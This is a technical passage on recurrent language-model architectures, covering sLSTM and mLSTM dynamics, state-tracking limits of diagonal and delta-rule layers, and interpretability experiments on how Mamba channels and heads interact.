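An sLSTM layer has a vector of cells, each with a content number c and a normalizer n. For the new content and each of the three gates, it first computes

g̃_t = W_g x_t + R_g y_{t−1} + b_g, with g = z, i, f or o.

The matrix W_g weighs the current input, and the recurrent matrix R_g weighs the layer's previous output. Then z_t = tanh(z̃_t), i_t = exp(ĩ_t) and o_t = σ(õ_t), while f_t is either a sigmoid or an exponential. The state and output are

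c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t,  n_t = f_t ⊙ n_{t−1} + i_t,  y_t = o_t ⊙ c_t / n_t,

with the division entry by entry. The xLSTM papers call this output the hidden state and write it as h_t.

The term R_g y_{t−1} puts sLSTM in a different class from mLSTM. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) leaves this term out of its sLSTM gates. If the new content, like these gates, depended only on the input, each cell would have a fixed basis with input-dependent decay, much like RG-LRU.

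A single cell is enough to show the effect of the term. Let the biases hold f and i at 0.5, so that a normalizer of 1 stays at 1, and set the output gate to 1. If R_z is 3 and u_t stands for the contribution of the current input, the cell follows

c_t = 0.5 c_{t−1} + 0.5 tanh(3c_{t−1} + u_t).

When u_t is 0, the update is not linear in the old state. A state of 0 stays at 0 and a state of 0.5 goes to 0.703. A linear update would double the new state when the old one doubles, so it would take a state of 1 to 1.405, but the actual result is 0.998.

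The sLSTM update isn't linear in h, and no change of basis can make it linear. If the update were Λz plus a write in some coordinates z = P⁻¹h, then in the original coordinates it would be PΛP⁻¹h plus a write, which is linear in h. sLSTM therefore has no exact modes.

The memory-mixing cell does have exact blocks. Beck and colleagues (2024) divide the cells into heads and make every R_g block-diagonal, so a cell's gates receive previous outputs only from its own head. Everything else in the recurrence acts on each cell separately, as *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) also describes for a general class of recurrent networks. Once the layer's inputs x_1 to x_t are known, each head can therefore be run without the others. With four heads, each R_g also has only a quarter as many weights as a full matrix.

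A head splits further only if its cells form groups with no recurrent weights between them in any of the four matrices. Training is unlikely to produce so many exact zeros. In mLSTM, by contrast, the columns within a head are already independent.

### The one-step Jacobian

The usual substitute for modes in a nonlinear system is its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a very small change in the old state affects the new one. For an sLSTM head, take the state to be (c, n, y), since the next step uses all three, and keep x_t fixed. A small change δy_{t−1} in the old output changes each g̃_t by R_g δy_{t−1}. With a sigmoid forget gate, the product rule gives

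δc_t = f_t ⊙ δc_{t−1} + M_t δy_{t−1},  δn_t = f_t ⊙ δn_{t−1} + N_t δy_{t−1},

where

M_t = diag(f_t(1 − f_t)c_{t−1}) R_f + diag(i_t z_t) R_i + diag(i_t(1 − z_t²)) R_z,

N_t = diag(f_t(1 − f_t)n_{t−1}) R_f + diag(i_t) R_i.

All products inside diag( ) are entry by entry. Differentiating the output in the same way gives

δy_t = (o_t/n_t) ⊙ (δc_t − (c_t/n_t) ⊙ δn_t) + diag(o_t(1 − o_t)c_t/n_t) R_o δy_{t−1}.

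Substituting the first two lines into the last gives the full Jacobian, which is 3m-by-3m for a head with m cells. The forget gate contributes a separate decay for each cell, and all the mixing between cells comes from the recurrent matrices. The factors in front of those matrices depend on the current state, so the same token can give different Jacobians in different states.

In the one-cell example, n is constant and y equals c, so the Jacobian is the scalar 0.5 + 1.5(1 − z_t²). It is 2 at c = 0 and about 0.515 at c = 0.995.

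### What linearization can and cannot tell

Both of these points, and a third at −0.995, are fixed points when u_t is 0, meaning that a cell at any of them stays there. The Jacobian correctly describes what happens close to each one. A small disturbance at 0 doubles at the first step, so the cell soon leaves 0, while one at 0.995 shrinks by almost half at each step.

The cell settles into one of two stable states, near 0.995 or −0.995, so it can store one bit, the sign of c, for as long as the input contribution stays near 0. Neither linear approximation shows that there are two stable states. Under the approximation at 0, the state keeps doubling, and the approximation at 0.995 suggests a memory with a time constant of 1.5 tokens.

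The approximation also fails for large inputs. When the state is 0.995, a token with u_t = −6 moves it almost exactly to 0, while the linear approximation around u_t = 0 predicts a change of only −0.03. A second such token moves the state to −0.5, and it then settles at −0.995.

Linearizing along a trajectory means computing a Jacobian at every step of an actual run and multiplying them. The product gives, to first order, the effect of a small change at an early step on a later state. This helps identify which cells were sensitive at which tokens. But if the example cell stays at 0.995 for twenty tokens with no input, the product is about 0.000002, which makes the starting state look irrelevant even though starting at −0.995 would have changed the final state completely.

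Frozen-coefficient analysis treats the gates and writes computed on one input as constants and studies the resulting linear system. It reproduces the original run exactly, but it fails when someone changes the state, because the real gates and new content would change too. In the example, it gives a factor of 0.5 per step everywhere, including at c = 0, where small disturbances actually double. For mLSTM, the same method exactly predicts how changing the memory affects later memory, provided the layer's inputs stay the same.

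The *FlashRNN* software can leave out the feedback through R when computing gradients, which speeds up training but, according to Pöppel and colleagues, typically makes it converge less well. Beck and colleagues keep the feedback but clip its gradient to a magnitude of 10 to prevent exploding gradients. When clipping occurs, the computed gradients differ from the true Jacobian products. Rerunning the head from the altered state is a better way to measure the effect of a large change, such as deleting a cell's content.

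### Which cells trained models use

The notation xLSTM[a:b] gives the ratio of mLSTM to sLSTM blocks (Beck et al., 2024). A 48-block xLSTM[7:1] has 42 mLSTM blocks and 6 sLSTM blocks, while xLSTM[1:0] has only mLSTM blocks. After training on 300 billion tokens, the two versions had nearly the same perplexity at the smallest size, about 160 million parameters, with 14.60 for xLSTM[7:1] and 14.63 for xLSTM[1:0]. At the largest size, 1.4 billion, xLSTM[1:0] was slightly better, with 8.89 against 9.00. The sLSTM blocks therefore brought no clear benefit in ordinary language modelling. They also slow training because each step needs the previous output, so the GPU can't process the tokens in parallel.

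The largest openly released model in the family, xLSTM 7B, uses only mLSTM cells. Beck and colleagues (2025) chose mLSTM because its training can run in parallel, and they trained the model on 2.3 trillion tokens. It has 32 blocks with 8 heads each, and each head stores a 256-by-512 matrix. These matrices contain about 33.6 million numbers in total, but only 256 decay values, one per head, control how fast they fade at each token. The two gates' arguments are limited to the range from −15 to 15, so a head can keep or erase nearly everything at a single token.

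The 7B model also drops the short convolution used in earlier mLSTM blocks. Its keys, values and gates depend only on the layer's input at the current token, so Rochau's swap test applies directly to the weights between writes and reads in each layer, before normalization.

*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) converts Llama, Qwen and Olmo models by replacing every attention layer with a combination of mLSTM and attention limited to the first four tokens of the text and a window of recent tokens. One gate per head blends the two outputs, so the recurrent state contributes only part of the head's output.

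These converted models keep the original mLSTM division because Hauzenberger and colleagues found that a normalization layer just before the output projection made the converted model match the model it came from less closely. The converted models also pass keys and queries through a softmax, which makes every entry positive. The mLSTM output is then a true weighted average of stored values, so removing one write increases the weights of all the others. Contributions from individual writes therefore need the same care as in the earlier example, whereas in xLSTM 7B the main obstacle to isolating them is the later normalization layer.

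*xLSTM-Mixer* (2024), a model for forecasting several related time series, stacks sLSTM blocks without any mLSTM. Its recurrent matrices mix cells only within heads, and the split into heads is the only exact decomposition. For xLSTM 7B and the converted language models, the linear analysis of Mamba-2 applies to the recurrent memory, and the nonlinear steps come after the memory read.

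## What a fixed basis costs in tracking state

Mamba, RWKV-6 and mLSTM each use the same basis for every input, which makes them fast to train and easy to split into parts. One reason to give up the fixed basis is that it makes the transitions commute, and a layer with commuting transitions handles a simple kind of state-tracking task badly.

If a ball starts in the first of three boxes, swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 2 and then those of boxes 2 and 3 moves it to box 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to box 2. Order matters in the same way when a computer program swaps the values of variables.

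A recurrent layer can follow the ball with a state of three numbers, 1 for the box that holds it and 0 for the others. The two swaps are then the transitions

The matrix S₁₂ has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the matrix S₂₃ has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

Without any writes, applying S₁₂ and then S₂₃ turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1), and the opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). Commuting matrices would give the same state in either order.

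In state tracking, the text lists a sequence of updates, and the model has to work out the result. If every update is reversible, the updates and all their combinations form a group. The group is Abelian if the order of its updates never matters. The six rearrangements of three objects form a non-Abelian group, S₃, and the 120 rearrangements of five objects form S₅. Many experiments use A₅, the 60 rearrangements in S₅ that take an even number of swaps.

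### A bound from circuit depth

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares recurrent layers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates may take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it.

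If all the transitions of a layer share one basis, multiplying them reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers separately for each mode. A constant-depth threshold circuit can multiply a long list of numbers and add up the contributions of all the writes, so it can compute the whole layer, and also a stack of a fixed number of layers. Merrill and colleagues prove this for real rates and numbers whose bit length may grow with the logarithm of the text length. Their bound also covers S4, and an earlier result puts attention-only models in the same class.

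Composing rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, so if constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Therefore, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no model of this kind can track five objects through texts of every length.

Whether the classes differ appears to be still an open question. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, still has to assume that they do. The proofs that VP differs from VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, came out later that month, but they address a different question, namely how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent of a matrix.

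Tracking S₃ is in TC⁰, so the circuit bound leaves the three-box case open. The answer depends on how a single layer's writes can change the state.

### What the write adds

Terzić and colleagues, in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, consider a layer that starts from an encoded initial state and never writes to it. After any text, the layer's state is a product of transitions applied to that initial state. If the transitions share a basis, their product is the same in every order, so the layer can emulate only commutative automata. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the machine's state.

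The condition that nothing is written matters a great deal. After two tokens, a layer with writes b₁ and b₂ has the state

h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂b₁ + b₂.

Two updates of the form h ← Ah + b turn a state h₀ into A₂A₁h₀ + A₂b₁ + b₂. If the transitions commute, the first term is the same in either order, but A₂b₁ + b₂ generally is not. Suppose a program sets x to 4 and later sets it to 2. A layer with one state number can handle this by using a decay of 0 and writing the new value at each assignment, so its final state depends only on the last assignment. Mamba can get very close to a decay of 0 with a large step size.

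With writes, a layer can track the ball using a single number, h. When h is divided by 6, a remainder of 0, 2 or 4 means the ball is in box 1, 2 or 3, respectively. To swap boxes 1 and 2, the layer replaces h with 2 − h, and to swap boxes 2 and 3, it replaces h with −h. Both transitions multiply h by −1, so they commute, and only the writes (2 and 0) differ. Starting from 0, the first swap followed by the second gives −2, which has remainder 4 and correctly places the ball in box 3. The opposite order gives 2, which correctly places it in box 2.

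However, h can grow without limit. A swap of boxes 2 and 3 followed by one of boxes 1 and 2 adds 2 to h, so a thousand such pairs take it from 0 to 2,000. Eventually h becomes too large to store in a fixed number of bits. Well before that, the readout has to compute remainders for numbers larger than any that occurred in training.

In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove that, at finite precision, one layer with diagonal transitions, real or complex, can track a group only if the group is Abelian. The result holds for any write and any readout.

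Their proof goes through the ways a reversible update can change one coordinate of the state. If the update shrinks the coordinate towards some value, repeating it erases what the coordinate held. But repeating any update in a finite group enough times returns the tracked objects to where they were, so the readout can't rely on that coordinate. If the update makes the coordinate grow or drift, repeating it takes the coordinate out of range. The only other possibility is rotation around a centre. Two rotations around different centres can combine into a shift, as h → −h and h → 2 − h do, and repeating the shift also takes the coordinate out of range. All rotations of a coordinate must therefore share a centre, so they commute.

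This theorem covers three boxes and needs no assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹. It also covers Mamba-3's rotations, which are complex diagonal transitions. But the proof assumes that updates are composed exactly, so it might not apply to a layer that exploits rounding errors.

Terzić and colleagues trained complex diagonal layers on two groups of 60 elements, one commutative and one not, using sequences of up to 90 tokens, and tested them on sequences of up to 600. Without writes and with a linear readout, the best run scored 100% on the commutative group and 8.35% on the other. Adding writes and a nonlinear readout raised the second score to 61.0% but lowered the first to 81.7%. A layer that mixes a small dictionary of dense transition matrices scored 100% on both. The diagonal layers with writes and a nonlinear readout learned the non-commutative group at training lengths but did worse on longer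 sequences, as the remainder example would suggest. It is unknown whether they used a solution similar to the one in that example.

### What a diagonal layer can measure between two tokens

*Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion without assuming limited numerical precision. It characterizes the functions that a sufficiently wide selective layer can approximate in continuous time, when a gating signal computed from the input drives the transition. With dense transitions, the weight between a write at time s and a read at time t can be any continuous function of the signal's path from s to t, whereas with diagonal transitions it can depend only on the signal's net change over that interval. For a Mamba channel, this net change is the elapsed clock time.

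Dense transition matrices can track state without being trained. If they are random and the state is wide enough, training only a linear readout is enough with probability close to 1.

Both teams tested their theory on A₅. Merrill and colleagues found that a single layer of either a nonlinear recurrent network or a linear model with dense, input-dependent transitions learned the task, while S4, Mamba and attention models needed more layers as the sequences grew. Muca Cirone and colleagues found that a dense linear model reached 90% accuracy on 20 tokens with one block, while S4, Mamba and attention models fell short of that with up to four.

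The circuit bound can't fully explain these failures. S4, Mamba and attention models also needed more layers for a non-commutative group that TC⁰ circuits can handle. These models may be unable to represent a solution at fixed depth, or training may not find one.

### Designs that let the directions change

Dense transitions would remove the limit, but multiplying them is expensive. Several designs therefore use cheaper matrices that still don't commute.

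Some failures to track state come from the sign of a model's decays rather than from its fixed basis. Parity, the task of telling whether the count of 1s in an input is even or odd, is an example. It is like tracking a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. Order is irrelevant, so one mode is enough, but that mode has to be multiplied by −1 at each flip. Shakerinava and colleagues credit Grazzi and colleagues (2025) with the proof that, at finite precision, a linear recurrent model can solve parity at every length only if some layer has a negative eigenvalue. Mamba's decays are always positive, so it does not meet this condition. A Mamba variant with decays between −1 and 1 keeps the fixed basis, and a single layer of it, trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens, solved parity at 1,000 tokens.

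The corresponding change in DeltaNet is to let the erase strength β range up to 2 instead of 1. With β = 2 and the key k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the transition I − βkkᵀ is S₁₂, the swap of boxes 1 and 2. With β = 1, the same key averages the two boxes, so a ball in either one becomes half a ball in each. With β = 2, the key (0, 1, −1)/√2 swaps boxes 2 and 3. One layer can therefore follow any sequence of swaps of neighbouring boxes, but it needs both the negative eigenvalue and the change in the key's direction.

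Grazzi and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with β no greater than 1 that uses rounding to tell even-length strings from odd ones. The paper also reports experiments with models of 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 assignments to variables and tested on up to 64,000. Models with β up to 1 and models with β up to 2 both generalize perfectly when a variable is only set to a new value or increased by a number. When swaps are included, the models with β up to 2 remain accurate to about ten times the training length, while those with β up to 1 deteriorate as soon as the sequences exceed it.

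A single delta-rule step can swap the contents of two boxes, but a token may require more, such as moving the contents of all three boxes one place round, which takes two swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several delta-rule steps per token, so the transition is a product of factors of the form I − βkkᵀ. Two factors with β = 2 produce a rotation by twice the angle between their keys. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that k − 1 factors are enough for any rearrangement of k objects, so five objects need at most four. With one factor, the layer is DeltaNet. Adding factors brings it closer to a dense transition but requires more computation per token.

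Peng and colleagues prove that a fixed number of RWKV-7 layers can recognize every regular language, meaning every set of strings that some finite automaton can identify. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also lists RWKV-7, DeltaNet and PD-SSM among the designs whose transitions add state-tracking ability. The theorem covers what RWKV-7 could do with suitable weights. In the released models, however, every decay is above 0.545 and the erase strengths are below 1, so no eigenvalue of a transition can fall below about −0.455. A swap has an eigenvalue of −1, so these models can't make an exact swap in one transition.

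Changing directions alone is also not enough. Siems and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues available to a single layer can prevent it from tracking S₅. Three layers of their Complex KDA, which adds rotations to KDA, can track every finite group in exact arithmetic.

PD-SSM, from *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), uses the transition P_tD_t, where D_t is a complex diagonal matrix and each column of P_t has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Here P_t is part of the transition, not a change of basis. If each coordinate stands for one state of an automaton, each column of P_t specifies where that state goes next. S₁₂ and S₂₃ already have this form. P_t can also send two states to the same next state, which a reversible update cannot do. The product of two such transitions has the same form, so combining them takes on the order of N operations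 for a state of N numbers.

PD-SSM was slow mainly because of how it generated P_t. For every token, it mixed dense matrices from a trained dictionary and then kept the largest entry in each column, which made it more than 40 times slower than Mamba-2. In *FLASH PD-SSM*, Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues (2026) reduce each dictionary matrix to its largest entries once per training step, then select one matrix for each token. This cuts the memory for the transitions by a factor of N, the number of values in the state. They prove that one layer with a state of this size and a linear readout can still emulate any automaton with N states. Selecting a matrix is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

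The comparison used two-layer models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. The tasks were parity, tracking a position on a ring of five places, arithmetic modulo 5, and even pairs, an easier task on which every model below scored at least 98%. The average includes all four tasks.

| Model | Transition | Parity | Ring | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
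| Mamba-2 | One positive decay per head | 54.2% | 48.4% | 33.1% | 58.9% |
| Mamba-3 | Decay and rotation in fixed planes | 76.5% | 69.0% | 46.8% | 73.0% |
| DeltaNet | One delta-rule step, β up to 1 | 57.8% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 62.5% |
| DeltaNet, wider range | One delta-rule step, β up to 2 | 97.7% | 46.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Several delta-rule steps | 98.0% | 46.3% | 78.4% | 80.7% |
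| PD-SSM | One 1 per column, times a diagonal matrix | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| Flash PD-SSM | The same, picked from a dictionary | 99.0% | 92.7% | 94.7% | 96.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on parity and 20% on the ring and arithmetic tasks. The models' scores are weaker evidence for changing directions than they look, because parity and the ring are both commutative, so Mamba-3's fixed planes could represent either one exactly. Gated DeltaProduct could also represent the ring, with two factors per token, but neither model learned the ring reliably.

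Carzaniga and colleagues also tested language models on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. They added up to four recurrent layers to existing hybrid models, trained only those layers on descriptions with up to 6 changes, and tested on descriptions with up to 26. In a Granite 4 model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 90.68% with Flash PD-SSM, 85.32% with Mamba-2 and 84.12% with DeltaNet. In a Nemotron-H model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were much closer: 91.77% with Flash PD-SSM, 89.14% with Mamba-2 and 90.45% with DeltaNet.

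Better state tracking doesn't automatically make a better language model. At 100 million parameters, a model with only Flash PD-SSM layers scored 10.8% on LAMBADA, which requires recalling words from the context, while DeltaNet scored 23.0%. Mixing the two kinds of layer closed the gap.

### Depth, attention and written-out reasoning

Sharing one basis across all transitions lets a single layer be split into fixed modes, but it also limits the layer's ability to track state that depends on the order of inputs. The layer can still remember which of several values came last, or follow reversible updates for a limited time. At finite precision, however, it can't follow non-commuting, reversible updates indefinitely.

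A second layer can recover some of this ability, and Shakerinava and colleagues give a construction for S₃. The first layer keeps a sign that flips at every swap. The second keeps a point on a circle, and some tokens turn it by 120 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on that sign. Swap X only flips the sign, while swap Y flips the sign and then turns the point. Starting from a positive sign, X followed by Y turns the point by +120 degrees, because the second flip makes the sign positive again before the turn. If Y comes first, the sign is negative at the turn, so the point moves by −120 degrees.

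Both layers are diagonal, so an analyst could split each one into exact modes. The order of the swaps affects the result only because the first layer's state sets the second layer's rotation. An analyst who studied the second layer with its rotations held constant would miss this dependence.

They prove that k diagonal layers can track a group exactly when it can be built from at most k Abelian groups by successive extensions. S₃ requires two. S₅ and A₅ can't be built this way, so at finite precision no number of diagonal layers is enough. Muca Cirone and colleagues, who don't limit precision, show that a long enough chain of diagonal layers can approximate anything a dense layer can.

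Training often fails to find these solutions. In experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues, two-layer complex diagonal models failed on S₃ beyond the training lengths, while an ordinary one-layer nonlinear network reached 1,000 tokens. When training started close to the known solution, the diagonal model learned the task and generalized to at least four times the training length.

Combining attention with Mamba layers doesn't escape the circuit bound, because attention-only models are also in TC⁰, but it does help with recall. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads n bits and then a position, and must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string. With a fixed number of bits per value, a model with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing any intermediate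 tokens. An attention-only model must first write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the input length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs at least n − 1 bits of state, however much it writes, because it has to store the string before it knows which bit to return.

A model can also use written-out reasoning in place of a recurrent state. If it writes down the contents of all the boxes after every swap, it only has to compute one swap at each step, and the bounds on a single pass through the layers no longer apply to the task as a whole.

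An architecture's capacity to track state is a poor predictor of whether a trained language model will do it. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that some linear recurrent designs now solve A₅ almost perfectly, but that real discourse also introduces new entities and relations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found that the pretrained Olmo-3-Hybrid 7B scored at chance on sequences with swaps, whatever their length, even though its Gated DeltaNet layers allow β up to 2 and small hybrids of the same type learned the task when trained on it directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when variables only received new values. On increments and swaps, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

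## How separate channels and heads influence one another

In the two-layer construction for S₃, each layer splits exactly into modes, but the first layer's state controls the second layer's rotation. Trained models contain many such dependencies, both between layers and within them. Channels and heads have separate recurrences only once the layer has fixed its coefficients (its transitions, writes and reads).

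### Independence given the coefficients

Let h_p(t) be the state of channel or head p at token t. In Mamba, RWKV, mLSTM and delta-rule layers, it follows

h_p(t) = A_p(t) h_p(t−1) + w_p(t),

where A_p(t) is the transition and w_p(t) is what the token adds. No other channel's or head's state appears on the right-hand side. Anyone who knows A_p and w_p at every token can therefore compute the states of p without computing any others.

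An experiment's effect on other channels depends on whether it changes a state or an input. Suppose an experimenter sets the state of channel 1 in layer 5 to zero at token 10 and reruns the model on the same text. Channel 2 of layer 5 goes through the same states as before, because layer 5 computes its coefficients from the output of layer 4, which hasn't changed. If the experimenter instead replaces the word at token 10, the transitions and writes of almost every channel can change at once, even though the channels have separate recurrences.

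A change to one state can spread to other states in the same layer in two cases. In an sLSTM head, memory mixing carries the change to the head's other cells at the next token. When the model is generating text, the change can also lead to a different next token, which then affects the input to every layer.

### Routes from one channel to another

Mamba-1 couples its channels before the recurrence by computing the coefficients from all the channels together. A large input in channel 2 can therefore make channel 1's state decay faster, even though channel 2's input is not added to that state.

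The short convolution treats each channel separately, but it comes before this computation, so a token's coefficients also depend on the few tokens before it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses this in a recall circuit for a simplified Mamba-2. With a convolution over two tokens, the layer writes each token under a key that it computes from the previous one. If a list of name and city pairs contains "Ann Paris", the layer stores "Paris" under the key for "Ann", and a later "Ann" retrieves it. Replacing "Ann" in the list changes where the layer stores "Paris", even though "Paris" is the same.

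Channels also influence one another after the state is read, through normalization. Mamba-2 divides a layer's outputs by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of their squares. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) notes that Mamba-2 can't use softmax attention's normalization, because its keys and queries aren't necessarily positive. Suppose that two channels have outputs of 3 and 4. Their RMS is 3.54, so the normalized outputs are 0.85 and 1.13. If channel 2's output drops to zero, the RMS falls to 2.12 and channel 1's normalized output rises by two thirds, to 1.41, even though its state hasn't changed. xLSTM 7B normalizes each head separately, so this effect stays within a head.

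The output gate multiplies each channel's result by a number that the layer computes from its input. This can block a channel's state from the output completely. A channel can hold a large value for hundreds of tokens and affect the output only at the few tokens where its gate is open. The gate doesn't carry one channel's state into another.

The output projection then adds all the channels' results with trained weights, so each coordinate of the layer's output combines every channel. This step can also improve recall by combining heads. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* considers a variant in which each head has its own keys and queries. With suitable weights, M heads with N key coordinates each can recall stored pairs about as reliably as one head with MN coordinates. Each head returns the right value plus an error from other keys that partly match. Combining the heads reduces the variance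 of this error, so recall accuracy depends on all the heads together, even though they never exchange states.

The next layer uses this mixture to compute its step sizes and what it writes to and reads from its state. A state in layer 5 can therefore affect how long a channel in layer 6 keeps its contents.

### What frozen coefficients miss

Frozen-coefficient analysis ignores these routes when someone asks what would happen if the input changed. Consider one Mamba mode with a rate of −1 and a step size of softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), where x comes from another channel. Its decay is

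exp(−softplus(x)) = 1/(1 + e^x).

The old state is 1, and the mode's own input is 0, so the input adds nothing to the state. The new state therefore equals the decay, which is 0.5 when x is 0 and 0.269 when x is 1. An analyst who froze the decay at 0.5 would calculate a new state of 0.5 in both cases and wrongly report that x has no effect.

The derivative shows what is missing. Write the update as h_t = a h_{t−1} + b u, where a, b and u may all depend on x. With the old state held constant,

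dh_t/dx = b (du/dx) + [(da/dx) h_{t−1} + (db/dx) u].

The term outside the brackets is the effect through the value the layer writes, and the bracketed terms are the effect through the coefficients. Frozen-coefficient analysis keeps only the term outside the brackets. In the example, u is always 0, so the only nonzero term is (da/dx) h_{t−1}. This term equals −0.25 at x = 0, close to the actual change of −0.231 when x rises from 0 to 1.

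The missing term is proportional to the old state, so the error is largest when that state is large. If the state were 20 instead of 1, the same change in x would lower the new state by 4.6, and the frozen system would still show no effect. Reading from the state adds a similar term, because changing C_t changes the output even when the state stays the same.

The frozen system's output matches the model's exactly on the original input, so comparing the two outputs can't reveal this error. In Mamba, as in mLSTM, the frozen system still correctly predicts the effects of changes to a layer's own state. Its predictions fail when the input words change, or when a change to an earlier layer alters a later layer's coefficients.

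The derivative only approximates the effect of a large change in the input. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs and splits the change in Gated DeltaNet's retained memory exactly into two terms. The first is the new run's gate times the change in the previous state, and the second is the previous state in the original run times the change in the gate. In the scalar example, this gives 0.269 × 0 + 1 × (0.269 − 0.5) = −0.231.

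In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) show how much a trained model can depend on its changing coefficients. They gave Mamba-130M sequences of 256 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, so the model could predict the second copy only by using the first. They then replaced one kind of coefficient with its average in all 24 layers. Unlike freezing the values from a single run, averaging changes the model's output even on the original text, because it removes the coefficients' dependence on the input.

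Loss is given in nats, and a rise of one nat means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 2.7 times smaller. The intact model's loss was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first. Averaging B over sequences and positions cut this benefit to 0.39 nats, and averaging C cut it to 0.46. Loss on the first copy hardly changed, so the damage was specific to copying. Averaging the step size in the same way cut the benefit to 0.50 nats, but 2.70 nats remained when each position kept its own average step size. Giving B or C an average for each position didn't help. On this task, B and C must respond to the actual tokens, while a fixed schedule of step sizes can preserve part of the benefit.

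Averaging the coefficients of one layer at a time can understate this dependence. Kousar and Zia also studied MambaVision-T, an image classifier with six Mamba blocks and six attention blocks. Averaging all three coefficients lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points when done in a single Mamba block, but by 1.14 points when done in all six at once, about one and a half times the sum of the separate losses.

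### Are heads units of function?

A head with its own recurrence is easy to remove, but it may not have a distinct function. Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* on what they call the state sink, Mamba's tendency to use unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text. The name comes from the attention sink, the tendency of attention models to give a large share of their attention to the first token.

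They looked for the channels of Mamba-1 and the heads of Mamba-2 that respond to these boundaries, using four classes of token: the opening marker, line breaks, punctuation and words that follow a space. For each channel or head, they averaged the softplus input over tokens of one class and subtracted its average over other tokens. A channel or head responds to a class if this difference exceeds 0.5, and it is a specialist if it responds to only one class. Specialists for the opening marker make up 29.4% of the channels in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 but only 5.0% of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Another 35.4% of the Mamba-2 heads respond to exactly two classes.

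Jiang and Zhang then silenced the specialists for the opening marker in every layer and measured the loss on the eight tokens after the marker. For comparison, they silenced random sets of other units, equal in number. In Mamba-1, silencing the specialists raised the loss more than silencing random channels did, by 3.76 nats at 130 million parameters and 2.13 nats at 2.8 billion. On a second collection of texts, the differences were 3.76 and 1.64 nats. In Mamba-2, the extra loss ranged from 0.60 to 2.48 nats across eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two interventions and both collections. By this test, the units identified with the probe were important in both architectures.

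For Mamba-2, they also chose a second set of the same number of heads, those with the highest activation. At 1.3 billion parameters, each set contains 251 heads, 11 of which are in both. At 2.7 billion, each contains 254, with 13 in both. The table shows the extra loss in nats, relative to random sets of the same size, on the tokens after the opening marker and on line breaks that the model has to predict.

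| Silenced heads | 1.3B, after opening | 1.3B, line breaks | 2.7B, after opening | 2.7B, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activation | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activation without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

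The high-activation heads had the larger effect in all four comparisons, although they include almost none of the specialists. The few heads in both groups matter a great deal. In the smaller model, these 11 heads seem to account for the specialists' effect, because the other specialists did less damage than random heads. They don't explain all of it in the larger model, where the other 241 specialists raised the loss on line breaks by 6.58 nats.

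Silencing either set is harmful, as one would expect if both are necessary. If the sets were redundant, with either able to do the whole job alone, silencing one should do little harm while the other still works. Finding one such set doesn't rule out others.

The effects of silencing different sets of heads also aren't additive. In the larger Mamba-2, silencing the specialists raised the loss on line breaks by 7.50 nats, while silencing the heads that respond to two classes lowered it by 0.87. Silencing both raised it by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63 obtained by adding the two effects. The two-class heads therefore hurt performance on line breaks when the specialists are working, but help when the specialists are silenced.

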